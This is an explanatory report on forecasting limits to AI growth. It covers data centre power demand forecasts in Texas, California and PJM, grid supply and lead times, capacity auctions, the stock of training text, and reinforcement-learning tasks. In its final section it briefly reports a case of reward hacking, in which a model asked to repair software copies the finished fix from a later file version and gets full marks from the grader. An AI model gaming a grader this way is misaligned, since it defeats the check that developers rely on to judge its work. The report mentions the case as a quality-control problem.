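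There is better evidence for how much power data centres draw. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues worked with ERCOT's help to examine meter readings from 54 Texas data centres and cryptocurrency mines. Among sites with at least four and a half years of data, the highest load levelled off at 40 to 50 per cent of the approved connection after about two years. California's 67 per cent is well above this range. Using 45 per cent instead would lower the state's planning forecast from 4,855 MW to about 3,260 MW.

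Rosenberg and colleagues also started from a different list of projects, a commercial database made up mostly of projects that developers had announced publicly. They checked a sample against permits, satellite images and interviews. Their forecast for Texas data centres follows ERCOT's 2025 figures closely until 2027, then grows much more slowly. They think ERCOT's discounts were too small because ERCOT applied results from 2022–24 to projects due as late as 2032, many of which had no identifying details, even though distant projects have more time to fail.

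### The Texas forecast and rules in 2026

The overstatement in reported demand grew faster than the discounts applied to it. In April 2026 ERCOT published a preliminary forecast of 367,790 MW for 2032, more than four times the record peak at that time, 85,508 MW. Sinha (2026) reported in *ERCOT sees surge in power demand by 2030s amid data center growth* that the forecast was 111,318 MW without the new large and medium loads that utilities had reported. Few people in the industry found the higher figure credible, and ERCOT's chief executive said it was probably too high.

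According to Texas Scorecard, a new state rule lets ERCOT ask the regulator to adjust such a forecast if ERCOT has "actual historical realization rates" or other objective, independent evidence. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) describes two ways to make the adjustment. ERCOT could check what share of the large computing loads due by March 2026 had started up and apply that share to the rest. Or it could count projects that passed the entry tests for Batch Zero, a new process that studies large requests together instead of one at a time.

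ERCOT recommended Batch Zero, and the regulator agreed on 18 June. Commissioners said it would ground planning in actual numbers, according to ERCOT (2026). The process sorts requests of 75 MW or more into three classes:

- "Base Load" projects are mature and have completed their studies, so they keep their full allocation.
- "Studied Load" projects have shown that they control a site, posted financial security and signed a notarised statement. ERCOT then works out how much power the grid can reliably give them.
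- Excluded projects have to wait for a later batch.

Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework* (2026) sets out these conditions and gives April 2027 as the date for the first allocations.

The regulator told ERCOT to use only the Base Load number in the adjusted forecast. This removes most speculative projects, but it also leaves out every project still under study, some of which developers will certainly build. It also drops a useful part of the back-test, because a deed and a deposit show that a developer is serious but not how much of a 100 MW connection the finished site will use.

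The entry tests excluded less load than ERCOT had expected. In June it thought roughly 100 GW or more would qualify as Base or Studied Load. By September it had accepted 362 projects requesting 191.8 GW and excluded 373 requesting more than 300 GW, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). ERCOT warned that the numbers would change as developers disputed its decisions. If developers built all 362 projects and each drew half the power it requested, the new load would be about as large as the state's record peak demand.

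Governor Greg Abbott halted the process on 3 August, before ERCOT had sorted the projects into classes. He ordered ERCOT to verify data centre projects first, including by checking leases, deeds and permits. ERCOT planned to present the results in December and still aimed to finish the study by April, according to KERA News' *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026).

Even before the halt, ERCOT had not expected to have the adjusted forecast until mid-August. According to ERCOT's *SAWG Activity Update* (2026), it combined its new basic forecast with the large loads from its 2025 adjusted forecast for an earlier, preliminary submission to the body that oversees grid reliability across North America. That submission therefore still used the 2025 discounts, although the regulator had rejected historical rates as the basis for the new forecast.

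### PJM's entry criteria

PJM excludes some projects from its demand forecast and discounts others, under rules that depend on how soon the project is due. RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty* describes these rules, which PJM first applied in its 2026 forecast. A project due within three years counts only if it has a firm commitment, such as an agreement to take electric service or a commitment to construction. A later project can count if it has reached milestones such as control of its site or a financial commitment. If it hasn't, PJM applies a derating factor, which reduces the demand it counts from that project.

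The stricter test suits the near term because a large site due in two years should already have a contract and builders. If it has no contract, that is strong evidence that it will be late or never be built. It is normal for a site due in eight years to have no contract yet, so excluding all such sites would make the long-term forecast too low.

Committed projects can still be delayed or cancelled. In September 2026, PJM's independent market monitor told federal regulators that developers had already cancelled or delayed 4,017 MW of forecast data centre load, 42 per cent of the growth PJM had assumed. The figure combines cancellations with delays, but delayed sites will still need generating capacity when they open.

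### What happened when developers had to commit money

Utilities can also get more reliable requests by making them more expensive. Many now have large-load tariffs, which are special terms for very big customers that may include study fees, minimum monthly payments and charges for leaving early.

AEP Ohio had received about 30 GW of data centre requests, nearly three times its usual peak demand of 10.5 GW. In 2025 the state approved a tariff that required developers to prove they could pay, to cover non-refundable study fees and to accept exit charges. About 13 GW of the requests then went on to engineering studies and only 5.6 GW reached a signed contract, according to EPSA's *Better Load Forecasting Essential to Meeting Data Center Demand, Protecting Ratepayers* (2026). EPSA represents independent power producers, who compete with utilities that want to build their own plants.

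The 5.6 GW came on top of 12.2 GW already under contract, so AEP Ohio still had 17.8 GW of contracted projects due by 2035. RMI, a non-profit that supports clean energy, found that AEP Ohio's forecast demand for 2030 fell by about a third after the tariff. Indiana Michigan Power's forecast fell by about half after a settlement required customers to make long-term financial commitments and seek the regulator's approval before reducing their contracted capacity. Both forecasts were still large, at 7.6 GW for AEP Ohio and 3.2 GW for Indiana Michigan Power.

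Exelon, which owns utilities in the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, began requiring customers to sign binding agreements to provide credit, guarantee a certain amount of revenue and make up any shortfall. Its "high-probability" data centre load fell from 18 GW at the end of 2025 to about 11 GW in the second quarter of 2026, and projects under study fell from 43 GW to 25 GW. Utility Dive had reported a high-probability figure of 11 GW in 2025, so Exelon had added about 7 GW and then lost it once customers had to back their requests with money.

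Exelon's $41 billion investment plan did not change. Much of it may be unrelated to data centres, but a better forecast saves customers money only if it leads someone to build less.

In a 2026 framework that RMI summarises, the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners, which represents state regulators, recommended combining these methods. It advised regulators to strengthen tariffs, use the commitments in those tariffs to weight each project in a forecast, and back-test the forecasts. The methods support each other because deposits remove weak requests, while only back-testing can show how much load the projects that pay deposits tend to bring.

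### Whether the withdrawn projects were real

When a request disappears from the queue, the developer may have abandoned the project, moved it elsewhere or never intended to build it. The figures from Ohio, Indiana and Exelon don't show which, because they count only the requests that stayed.

Some of the missing load was certainly duplicate requests. Suppose a developer files the same 500 MW project with four utilities and will choose one. If each utility gives the request a 25 per cent chance, each counts 125 MW, and the four forecasts correctly add up to 500 MW. If all four then require a deposit, the developer drops three requests and keeps one, so total demand is still 500 MW.

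Other projects may have moved because the terms were better elsewhere. The Maryland office told PJM that developers were announcing very large sites in the western United States that could compete with sites in its region. Rosenberg and colleagues found that Texas's share of national growth levelled off in 2024, while the shares of the Southeast and parts of the Midwest and Great Plains grew. This is consistent with projects moving between regions but doesn't prove that any particular project did. Developers can also leave the queue and generate their own power, and their data centres then still use chips and gas but never appear in the utility's load.

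National evidence suggests that movement can't explain everything. A JP Morgan analysis from May 2026, cited by RMI, found that developers had not started building more than 60 per cent of the data centre capacity originally due in 2027. That capacity would be missing or late wherever it was located. Analysts who work from chip supply also tend to find utilities' national forecasts too high.

PJM needs to know whether a project withdrawn from AEP Ohio's queue moved to Indiana, because PJM's grid covers both AEP Ohio and Indiana Michigan Power. Anyone who uses utility queues to forecast national computing power also needs to know, though AEP Ohio itself does not.

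Utilities would have to compare their lists to identify duplicate requests. Pennsylvania's Load Forecast Accountability Act gives the state's regulator access to contracts between utilities and large customers, and encourages the regulator to work with PJM and other states to find projects that several utilities have counted. In Texas, legislators proposed in 2025 that developers disclose some duplicate requests, although Rábago thought the bill was too vague to achieve much. The US House of Representatives passed the Load Forecasting Enhancement Act on 15 September 2026. EPSA expects the act to make forecasts more transparent and urged the Senate to pass it.

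### Whether old discounts fit AI sites

Both states took their utilisation figures from data centres that mostly did work other than AI. Of the 54 Texas sites that Rosenberg and colleagues studied, six were large AI sites, 28 ran cloud services, 13 mined cryptocurrency and seven rented space to other companies. The California Energy Commission warns that its 67 per cent figure describes existing data centres and that AI sites may behave differently.

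AI sites will probably use more of their connections. A company that rents out space often reserves power for customers who arrive years later or never fill their racks. An AI developer that has spent billions of dollars on chips loses money whenever they sit idle, and because power is now scarce, the developer has a reason to fill its connection with chips. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres use 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity on average, while the typical daily peak in the Texas sample was only 20 to 30 per cent of the approved connection. These figures are only roughly comparable, because a developer may ask for a larger connection than its buildings can use.

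The new tariffs should also change the ratio. Appalachian Power has proposed that data centres in Virginia pay for at least 80 per cent of the demand in their contracts. A developer that expects to use 50 MW but asks for 100 MW would have to pay for 80 MW, so it has a reason to ask for less. If forecasters discount requests made under such terms by the same percentage as requests made when spare capacity cost almost nothing, they will discount them too much.

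If California's sites drew 90 per cent of the capacity they requested instead of 67 per cent, demand would be about 6,520 MW rather than the 4,855 MW in the planning forecast. That is still below the local reliability case, so local equipment would have some margin, but the state would have planned too little generation.

But AI sites may also be harder to finish. Exelon's chief financial officer said a typical request used to be about 50 MW and is now often 1,000 MW or more. Few projects of that size appear in any back-test, and a developer may build one in stages over many years, or stop after the first stage.

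If data centres use more of their connection capacity than assumed but fewer are completed, the two errors could cancel out. In Texas, ERCOT counted 27.6 MW of a 100 MW data centre backed only by an officer's letter. If AI sites drew 80 per cent of their connection capacity and completion stayed at ERCOT's assumed 55.4 per cent, the figure should be 44 MW. If completion also fell to 35 per cent, it should be 28 MW, and ERCOT's total would look accurate even though both of its factors were wrong. A back-test therefore has to measure completion and utilisation separately, and separate AI sites from cloud services and cryptocurrency mines.

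## Checking whether electricity supply can arrive on time

An estimate of data centre load is useful only alongside an estimate of the power available to serve it. Planners have to check how much each power station can deliver when the grid is closest to running short, and that everything the new load depends on will be in service on the day it switches on.

### What a power station counts for

Accredited capacity is the part of a plant's rated output, or nameplate capacity, that planners expect it to deliver when the risk of a shortage is highest. It is lower than nameplate capacity because solar farms produce nothing after sunset, and gas plants can break down or lose their fuel supply in cold weather.

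For its July 2026 auction of future supply, PJM received offers from plants and other resources rated at 179,986 MW. It accredited 139,595 MW of this, or 78 per cent, as dependable supply, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Using the rated total would have overstated dependable supply by about 40,000 MW. Customers who agree to use less power during a shortage also count as supply, and PJM credited them with 91 per cent of the reduction they offered.

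Accredited capacity can grow without much construction. In one PJM auction, the accredited capacity offered was 3,447 MW higher than in the previous auction, but the rated capacity of those offers was only 528 MW higher. Most of the increase came from PJM's higher accreditation factors.

Electricity supply can be tightest outside midsummer and midwinter. In October 2026, unusually warm weather arrived while many plants were shut for planned maintenance, and PJM told owners to postpone non-essential work, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*.

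### When the annual total is enough but the plan fails

An imaginary data centre will draw a constant 800 MW, or 7.0 TWh a year, from January 2029. The local utility plans 3,200 MW of solar farms. Their output will average 25 per cent of their rating, which is also 7.0 TWh a year.

But the riskiest hours mostly come after sunset, so the grid operator accredits the solar farms at 10 per cent, or 320 MW. Even without a reserve, the utility is 480 MW short. It adds a 600 MW gas plant, accredited at 80 per cent, which fills the gap exactly. The utility then has to compare dates.

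| Component | Ordered or approved | Lead time | In service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission line | January 2019 | 10 years | January 2029 |
| Gas plant | January 2025 | 4 years | January 2029 |
| Solar farms | January 2027 | 2 years | January 2029 |
| Data centre | January 2027 | 2 years | January 2029 |
| Substation transformer | January 2027 | 3 years | January 2030 |

The lead times for the line and the gas plant are roughly the real ones given in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and the other three are invented. The site can't run in 2029 because the transformer needed to lower the voltage for it is a year late. A forecast comparing total supply with total demand for 2029 would not have shown this. To avoid the delay, the utility would have had to order the transformer in January 2026, a year before the developer committed to the site.

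### How long real projects take

Power station developers, too, have to join a connection queue and wait while the grid operator studies what new equipment their plant would require. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tracks these queues across nearly all of the United States. According to the American Public Power Association's summary of the laboratory's July 2026 report, the median wait for a connection agreement is well over three years, and the time from request to operation is more than five.

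*Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), the laboratory's previous edition, found that the typical time from request to completion grew from 22 months for plants finished in 2008 to 55 months for those finished in 2024. For the 2024 group, the median time from signing an agreement to starting operation was 35 months. Permits and the search for buyers cause some of that delay, so faster grid studies won't remove all of it.

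Recent reforms may speed up the studies. The Vanguard USA's *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers* reports that a federal official said in October 2026 that the connection process can now take as little as 375 days. If that period covers everything up to a signed agreement, and the remaining steps still take 35 months, the best case is about four years in total.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, also regards the grid as a major bottleneck. In its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, it expects the world's data centre capacity to double from 120 GW by the end of the decade. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that renewable plants take one to five years, about as long as some very large data centres, but transmission work can take three to five times longer. For example, according to PJM's auction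 report, late transmission upgrades significantly affected how much power parts of its region can import, including Dominion's territory in Virginia, where many data centres are.

### How many proposed power plants get built

Of the generating and storage capacity that developers proposed between 2000 and 2020, only 13 per cent was operating by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75 per cent. Rates differ by type of plant. Rand and colleagues give these figures for requests made between 2000 and 2019, as of the end of 2024:

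| Type of plant | Share of requested capacity in operation | Share still active |
|---|---|---|
| Hydroelectric | 30% | 9% |
| Nuclear | 21% | 5% |
| Gas | 17% | 2% |
| Wind | 15% | 6% |
| Solar | 9% | 17% |
| Battery | 5% | 30% |

The figure for batteries will rise because many of those projects are still active. Large projects also fail more often than small ones. For gas, 30 per cent of requests led to a working plant, but those plants made up only 17 per cent of the capacity requested.

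A signed agreement improves the odds that capacity will come online, but less than one might expect. Of the capacity covered by agreements signed between 2000 and 2021, 42 per cent was running by the end of 2024, and developers had withdrawn 43 per cent.

These rates can serve as derating factors for supply. Gas projects in the queues totalled 253 GW at the end of 2025, and 17 per cent of that is 43 GW. Only about 46 GW had a draft or signed agreement, and 42 per cent of that is 19 GW. For comparison, developers planned to add 6.3 GW of gas plants in 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA).

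The old rates may be too low for today's queue. Grid operators now demand larger deposits, and developers withdrew more than 750 GW in 2025, so the projects that remain are probably stronger. A planner should also use a much higher rate for plants that are nearly finished. According to S&P Global, about 73 per cent of the battery projects due in the second quarter of 2026 started up on time, and most of the delayed capacity was expected a quarter later.

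### PJM's 2026 auction

PJM pays the owners of power stations to be available in a future year. The July auction was for the year from June 2028. PJM's target can be reconstructed from its published factors:

required accredited capacity = forecast peak load × (1 + reserve margin) × average accreditation

PJM's target is about 156,000 MW, based on a peak of about 165,950 MW, a reserve of 20 per cent and average accreditation of 78.34 per cent. PJM secured 149,182 MW, including plants that some utilities use to supply themselves, and fell 6,831 MW short.

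The higher accreditation factors did little to close the gap because, under the formula, they raised the target along with the supply. Forecast peak load rose by only 1,375 MW from the previous auction, which had fallen about 6,500 MW short, but the target rose by 3,613 MW.

PJM's target is meant to limit shortages to one day in ten years. Missing it leaves a reserve of 14.7 per cent and raises the risk of power cuts, but PJM (2026) said it may still be able to serve everyone. The risk could grow quickly if load keeps rising. A study for Pennsylvania's regulator found that, in the worst case, shortages could occur on more than 13 days a year (reported in DiGangi, 2026, *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*).

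A higher price would have added almost no electricity supply for 2028. PJM capped the auction price at $325 per megawatt per day, and simulated the auction without the cap. In the simulation, the bill rose by $13.3 billion, but supply rose by only 77 MW. The simulation reused offers that sellers had made under the cap, so it probably understates how much more they would have offered. But PJM held the auction only 23 months before the supply year, instead of the usual three years or more, and a gas plant that takes four years to build could not have been ready at any price. New plants and upgrades contributed only 525 MW.

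PJM then proposed a special purchase of new capacity, with contracts of up to 15 years. The plants have until the 2032/33 supply year to start operating, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*. Some could therefore start four years after the shortage they are meant to fix. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, suspended the purchase in September 2026, partly over who should pay. PJM now hopes to open bidding in March 2027 and will recalculate the shortfall first, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026).

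Utilities have lowered their forecasts of large loads, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think PJM may now need to buy as little as 630 MW, according to Howland's *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). A cut of only 4.4 per cent in forecast peak load would eliminate the original shortfall. At the proposed price limit of $555 per megawatt per day, 6,831 MW would cost about $1.4 billion a year, and 630 MW about $130 million. In November, PJM's market monitor and state consumer advocates asked it to postpone its December auction, warning of billions of dollars in unnecessary costs, according to Howland's *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (2026).

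### The federal order of June 2026

On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered PJM and five other grid operators to justify or change their rules for connecting large loads. It named five subjects, including faster studies, protection against shifting costs to other customers, and services for loads that can reduce their demand. It left the approval of power stations and retail prices to the states.

Each operator also had 30 days to explain how it would ensure enough generation. FERC asked for proposals under discussion, a schedule of votes and filings, and efforts to speed up construction. The list doesn't include a year-by-year comparison of expected megawatts with expected load, which a feasibility test needs. In July, PJM replied and pointed mainly to its special purchase and to a plan for serving large loads while capacity is short. FERC later suspended the purchase and rejected most of the plan.

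PJM responded on connection rules on 16 November, proposing to study new loads and new power stations together in a single 12-month process, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. The first application window would open in late November 2027, so the first studies would finish around the end of 2028, after the start of the supply year covered by the July auction.

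### Whether flexible data centres relax the limit

A data centre that uses less power during a shortage needs less accredited capacity behind it. CNA's *Explainer-Data centers' 'flexible' power usage could save the grid billions* reports that data centres surveyed by EPRI said they could cut peak demand by 10 to 30 per cent, depending on the type of site, and that some of the largest operators said they could cut more. Researchers at Duke University estimated that greater flexibility could save $40 billion to $150 billion of capital investment over ten years. The saving depends on whether the cuts come in the hours of greatest need and are certain enough for utilities to build less.

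Eliminating the July shortfall would have required PJM to cut its forecast peak by about 7.27 GW. If data centres could reduce their demand by 30 per cent, the top of EPRI's range, this would take 24 GW of data centres. At 10 per cent, the bottom of the range, it would take 73 GW. PJM's 2025 forecast included 30 GW of data centre growth between 2024 and 2030, so new sites could eliminate the shortfall at 30 per cent flexibility if about 80 per cent of that capacity took part, but they could not at 10 per cent.

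In the imaginary plan, flexibility would help only with some delays. If the gas plant were late, the data centre would have to cut 480 of its 800 MW, or 60 per cent, which is twice the upper end of EPRI's range. If the transformer were late, flexibility would not help, because the site would have no connection.

The cost of idle chips need not rule out occasional power cuts. A 1 MW site runs about 570 H100s, which cost $17 million at $30,000 each, or about $390 an hour over five years. At PJM's July price and 91 per cent accreditation, the site would earn about $108,000 a year for being ready to shut down, enough to cover about 275 idle hours. Interrupting service to the site's users could cost much more. In July, the reductions that electricity customers of all kinds offered PJM fell slightly, to 7,714 MW, even though the price was at its cap.

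OpenAI has agreed to draw up to 1 GW less from the grid at its planned 3.2 GW site in Georgia when supplies are tight. That is 31 per cent of the site's power, and about as much as the contract added beyond the capacity that Georgia's regulator had approved. But 1 GW is the maximum, and Georgia Power can safely plan on only the reduction that OpenAI must deliver in the worst hour. Most other arrangements for reducing demand are pilot projects or single agreements.

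In August, PJM proposed a general rule that would let large loads connect without enough new capacity to cover them if they agreed that PJM could cut the uncovered part of their demand first in a shortage, according to Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*. FERC rejected the proposal on 9 October because it intruded on the states' authority over retail rates and appeared to discriminate against large loads.

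### Whether on-site generation relaxes it

Generating power on site avoids the wait for a transmission line, which is how xAI started a 140 MW site in 122 days, but developers still have to wait for equipment. Some have put jet engines on their sites, probably because the grid is slow, but those are also in short supply, especially their turbine blades, according to Tom's Hardware. If turbines are the binding constraint, a developer that buys them for its own site may only delay someone else's power station.

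A site with no grid connection also needs spare turbines. Sixteen 50 MW turbines have a combined capacity of 800 MW, enough for an 800 MW load if they all run. If each is out of service 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 16 will be running together only 44 per cent of the time. The site would need 21 turbines to have full power for all but about four hours a year, and an interruption to the gas supply could still stop them all.

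A grid connection reduces a site's need for spare generators, but the grid must then be ready to supply the site when its own generators fail. In June, FERC allowed PJM customers with on-site generation to choose services that limit how much they draw from the grid, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). A planner can subtract the on-site supply from the load the grid must serve only if the site is required to shut down equipment when its generators stop.

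Backup generators need the same check. The Department of Energy estimates that the country has more than 35 GW of unused backup generation, about five times PJM's shortfall. But that is a national total, and the department's emergency order in October let PJM call on backup generators only as a last resort before declaring the highest level of grid emergency.

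## Checking whether there is enough training data

Language models learn mainly from text that people have already put on the web, and developers can't order much more of it the way they can order more chips and power. A planner therefore has to estimate how much usable text exists and how quickly the amount used in training runs is approaching that total. Both amounts are measured in tokens, which average about 0.8 of an English word.

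### Estimating the stock of text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) started from the number of pages in Google's index. The table follows the method of the paper's 2024 revision, using a middle value for each step.

| Step | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 250 billion | |
| Plain text on an average page | 7,000 bytes | 1,750 trillion bytes |
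| Bytes per token | 4 | about 440 trillion tokens |
| Share worth training on | 20% (range 10–40%) | about 88 trillion tokens |
| Gain from repeating the text | 4-fold (range 3–5) | equivalent of about 350 trillion |

Epoch AI's simulation, which samples from the full range of each input, gives a median of 510 trillion tokens before filtering, with a 95 per cent range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. After adjusting for filtering and repetition, it puts the stock at about 300 trillion, with a 90 per cent range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

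Most of the uncertainty comes from the page count, which could be from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. As a check, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the world's internet users have produced 3,100 trillion tokens of text. That figure includes private messages and closed platforms, so it is only an upper bound.

Researchers use experiments to find what share of raw web text is worth training on. In one, models did best when researchers discarded about 90 per cent of it. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites evidence that the benefit of filtering also depends on the computation available, so a developer with more chips may gain from text it previously discarded.

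Duplicates are another problem. The 10 to 40 per cent applies to text from which researchers have already removed copies, but *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) points out that near-copies and reworded templates survive this step, so there is less distinct text than the token count suggests.

### How much text a training run needs

A model's prediction error, or loss, falls as the model gets larger and as it sees more data. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, set out the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla law:

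loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and researchers fit the other values to experiments. E is the error that remains however large the model and dataset become. Since training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, a larger model means less data for a fixed amount of computation, and one combination gives the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues found that it was at about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D ÷ 20 for N gives:

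tokens = √(20 × computation ÷ 6)

A run of 10^27 FLOP then needs about 58 trillion tokens and a model with 2.9 trillion parameters. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the target in Epoch AI's study of 2030, needs about 820 trillion tokens. The second run uses 200 times the computation but only 14 times the data, because the data needed grows with the square root of computation. The smaller run fits easily within the estimated stock. The larger one needs almost three times the central estimate, though still within Epoch AI's range.

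Developers now often use far more data per parameter than the rule recommends, because a smaller model trained on more text costs less to run, which matters when millions of people use it. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about ten times the recommended number of tokens per parameter. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses only 49 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, which is about 670 per active parameter but only 21 per parameter overall. The table uses 670 because computation depends mainly on the active parameters.

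| Tokens per parameter | Data for 10^27 FLOP | Data for 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (Chinchilla rule) | 58 trillion | 820 trillion |
| 100 | 130 trillion | 1,800 trillion |
| 670 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 330 trillion | 4,700 trillion |

At DeepSeek's ratio, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would need the whole estimated stock of text. A developer short of text can instead train a larger model on the same data. Epoch AI calculates that this could provide gains equivalent to up to 100 times more computation before progress levels off, but the larger model would cost more to run.

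### The forecasts and their revision

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) forecast in *Will we run out of ML data?* that developers would exhaust high-quality text around 2024 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. They warned that these dates assumed no major improvement in how efficiently models use data, and they estimated only about a 20 per cent chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training by 2040.

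The 2024 revision moved the median date to 2028, with an 80 per cent range of 2026 to 2032. The 2022 forecast had assumed that about half of all high-quality text came from books, papers and other curated sources, which put the stock at about 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could work better than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models can learn from the same text several times raised it another two- to fivefold.

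The largest datasets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years, which matches the new date of 2028. A stock of 100 trillion would last until late 2026 and one of 1,000 trillion until 2029. The date therefore depends more on how fast datasets grow than on the size of the stock, since a tenfold difference in the stock moves it by less than three years.

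The 2022 forecast was right about demand but wrong about supply. Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024, more than the forecast's estimate of the entire stock of high-quality data.

It is too early to judge the 2024 forecast, and the evidence so far is mixed. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* states that developers of leading models have already exhausted high-quality public text and have to repeat it, but relies on earlier work for this claim. DeepSeek's figures suggest that this is not true of that company. It trained on 33 trillion tokens from a collection of more than 32 trillion, which is about one pass, and the collection is little more than a third of the 88 trillion in the first table. From Llama 3 to DeepSeek-V4, dataset size grew only about 1.5-fold a year. If that continued, datasets would reach 300 trillion tokens around 2031 or 2032. But this trend is based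 on only two companies, and the leading American developers rarely publish the size of their datasets.

Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, has also kept improving. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the loss of its models on the company's own code, where lower is better. The loss fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to about 0.76 for a model that made major discoveries in mathematics in 2026. OpenAI credits the steep recent improvement mostly to long-term research and investment in computing. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that the curve's shape could partly be a measurement artefact. These results don't show how much new text the later models used, so they can't rule out a shortage of data, but they do show that any shortage has not stopped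 progress.

### Repeating the same text

Repetition accounts for most of the gap between 88 trillion tokens and 350 trillion, so the estimate depends heavily on how much a model gains from training on the same text a second or fifth time. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that about four passes over the same text were almost as good as training on new text. Gains remained worthwhile up to about 16 passes and ended at about 40.

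Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured this by comparing models trained on repeated text with models of the same size trained on new text. In a second pass, a token was worth between 87 and 102 per cent of a new one. They then looked for the number of passes at which repeated tokens were worth half as much as new ones on average, and found that it roughly followed a formula:

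passes = 2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

This gives between five and six passes at 20 tokens per parameter and between ten and eleven at 300. With five passes, the four repeats add as much as two passes over new data of the same size, so the stock is equivalent to three times as much unique data. That is the bottom of the range in the first table.

Too much repetition makes a model worse, because it starts to memorise its data. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula in which each extra pass adds less but never does harm, so it can't represent this effect. Lovelace and colleagues found that each additional pass did more damage than the last, especially in larger models. They tested their own formula by training the models it predicted would be best. For 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the Chinchilla law gave 700 million parameters and ten passes, while their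 formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model predicted unseen text better.

Model size matters because the amount of text on the web is roughly fixed. When Chai and Xiong held the amount of distinct text constant, the best number of passes through it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. DeepSeek's model uses 49 billion parameters at a time. Results from such small models may not carry over exactly, but they give little support for a multiplier above four or five. Better training methods may help. Lovelace and colleagues cut the harm from repetition by about 70 per cent with much stronger weight decay, which discourages a model from relying on large parameter values.

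### Machine-written text and other media

Machine-written text is plentiful. OpenAI's models alone were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. Paying people to write that much would be far too expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

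Models that train repeatedly on other models' output can lose the variety of human writing, although mixing in human text reduces the damage. To avoid this loss, DeepSeek removes mass-produced and templated pages from its web data. As of 2024, synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and discard the wrong ones.

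Images and video would add less training data than their file sizes suggest. Villalobos and colleagues estimate stocks of 300 trillion tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video, counting each image or second of video as 30 tokens. Even if all these tokens were as useful as text, the combined stock would be only about four times as large as text alone, which would delay exhaustion by about 20 months if datasets kept growing 2.4-fold a year. Genetic databases and other scientific records are far larger, but it is unclear how useful they would be for training a language model.

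### Tasks and graders as the scarce input

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The grader may be a set of software tests or another model with a marking scheme. This kind of training can greatly improve a model without improving its ability to predict text. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports figures from Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, showing that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss but scored only 137.

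Developers therefore need tasks as well as text. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers, found that a task typically costs $200 to $2,000. The computing power to train on it may cost more. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assumed 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 per training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task five times. Their company builds such tasks, and they used the retail price of xAI's Grok 4, which may be well above the cost of running it. But if their estimate is roughly right, a bad task wastes more money on computing than it cost to buy.

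Training tasks are easy to find. SemiAnalysis counts more than 35 companies selling training environments, the simulated websites and software in which models practise, and *The Training Grounds* (2026) cites an average cost of about $4 for an environment written by AI. Reliable environments are scarcer, and Barber and Denain's interviewees named quality control as the main obstacle to producing more. For instance, a model asked to repair software may copy the finished repair from a later version of the same files and still get full marks from the grader.

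Difficulty also matters, because a model learns nothing from a task if every attempt gets the same score. If the model succeeds 2 per cent of the time, it has a 73 per cent chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. At 0.5 per cent, the chance is 27 per cent. Interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, and one suggested discarding tasks once the model succeeded about 70 per cent of the time.

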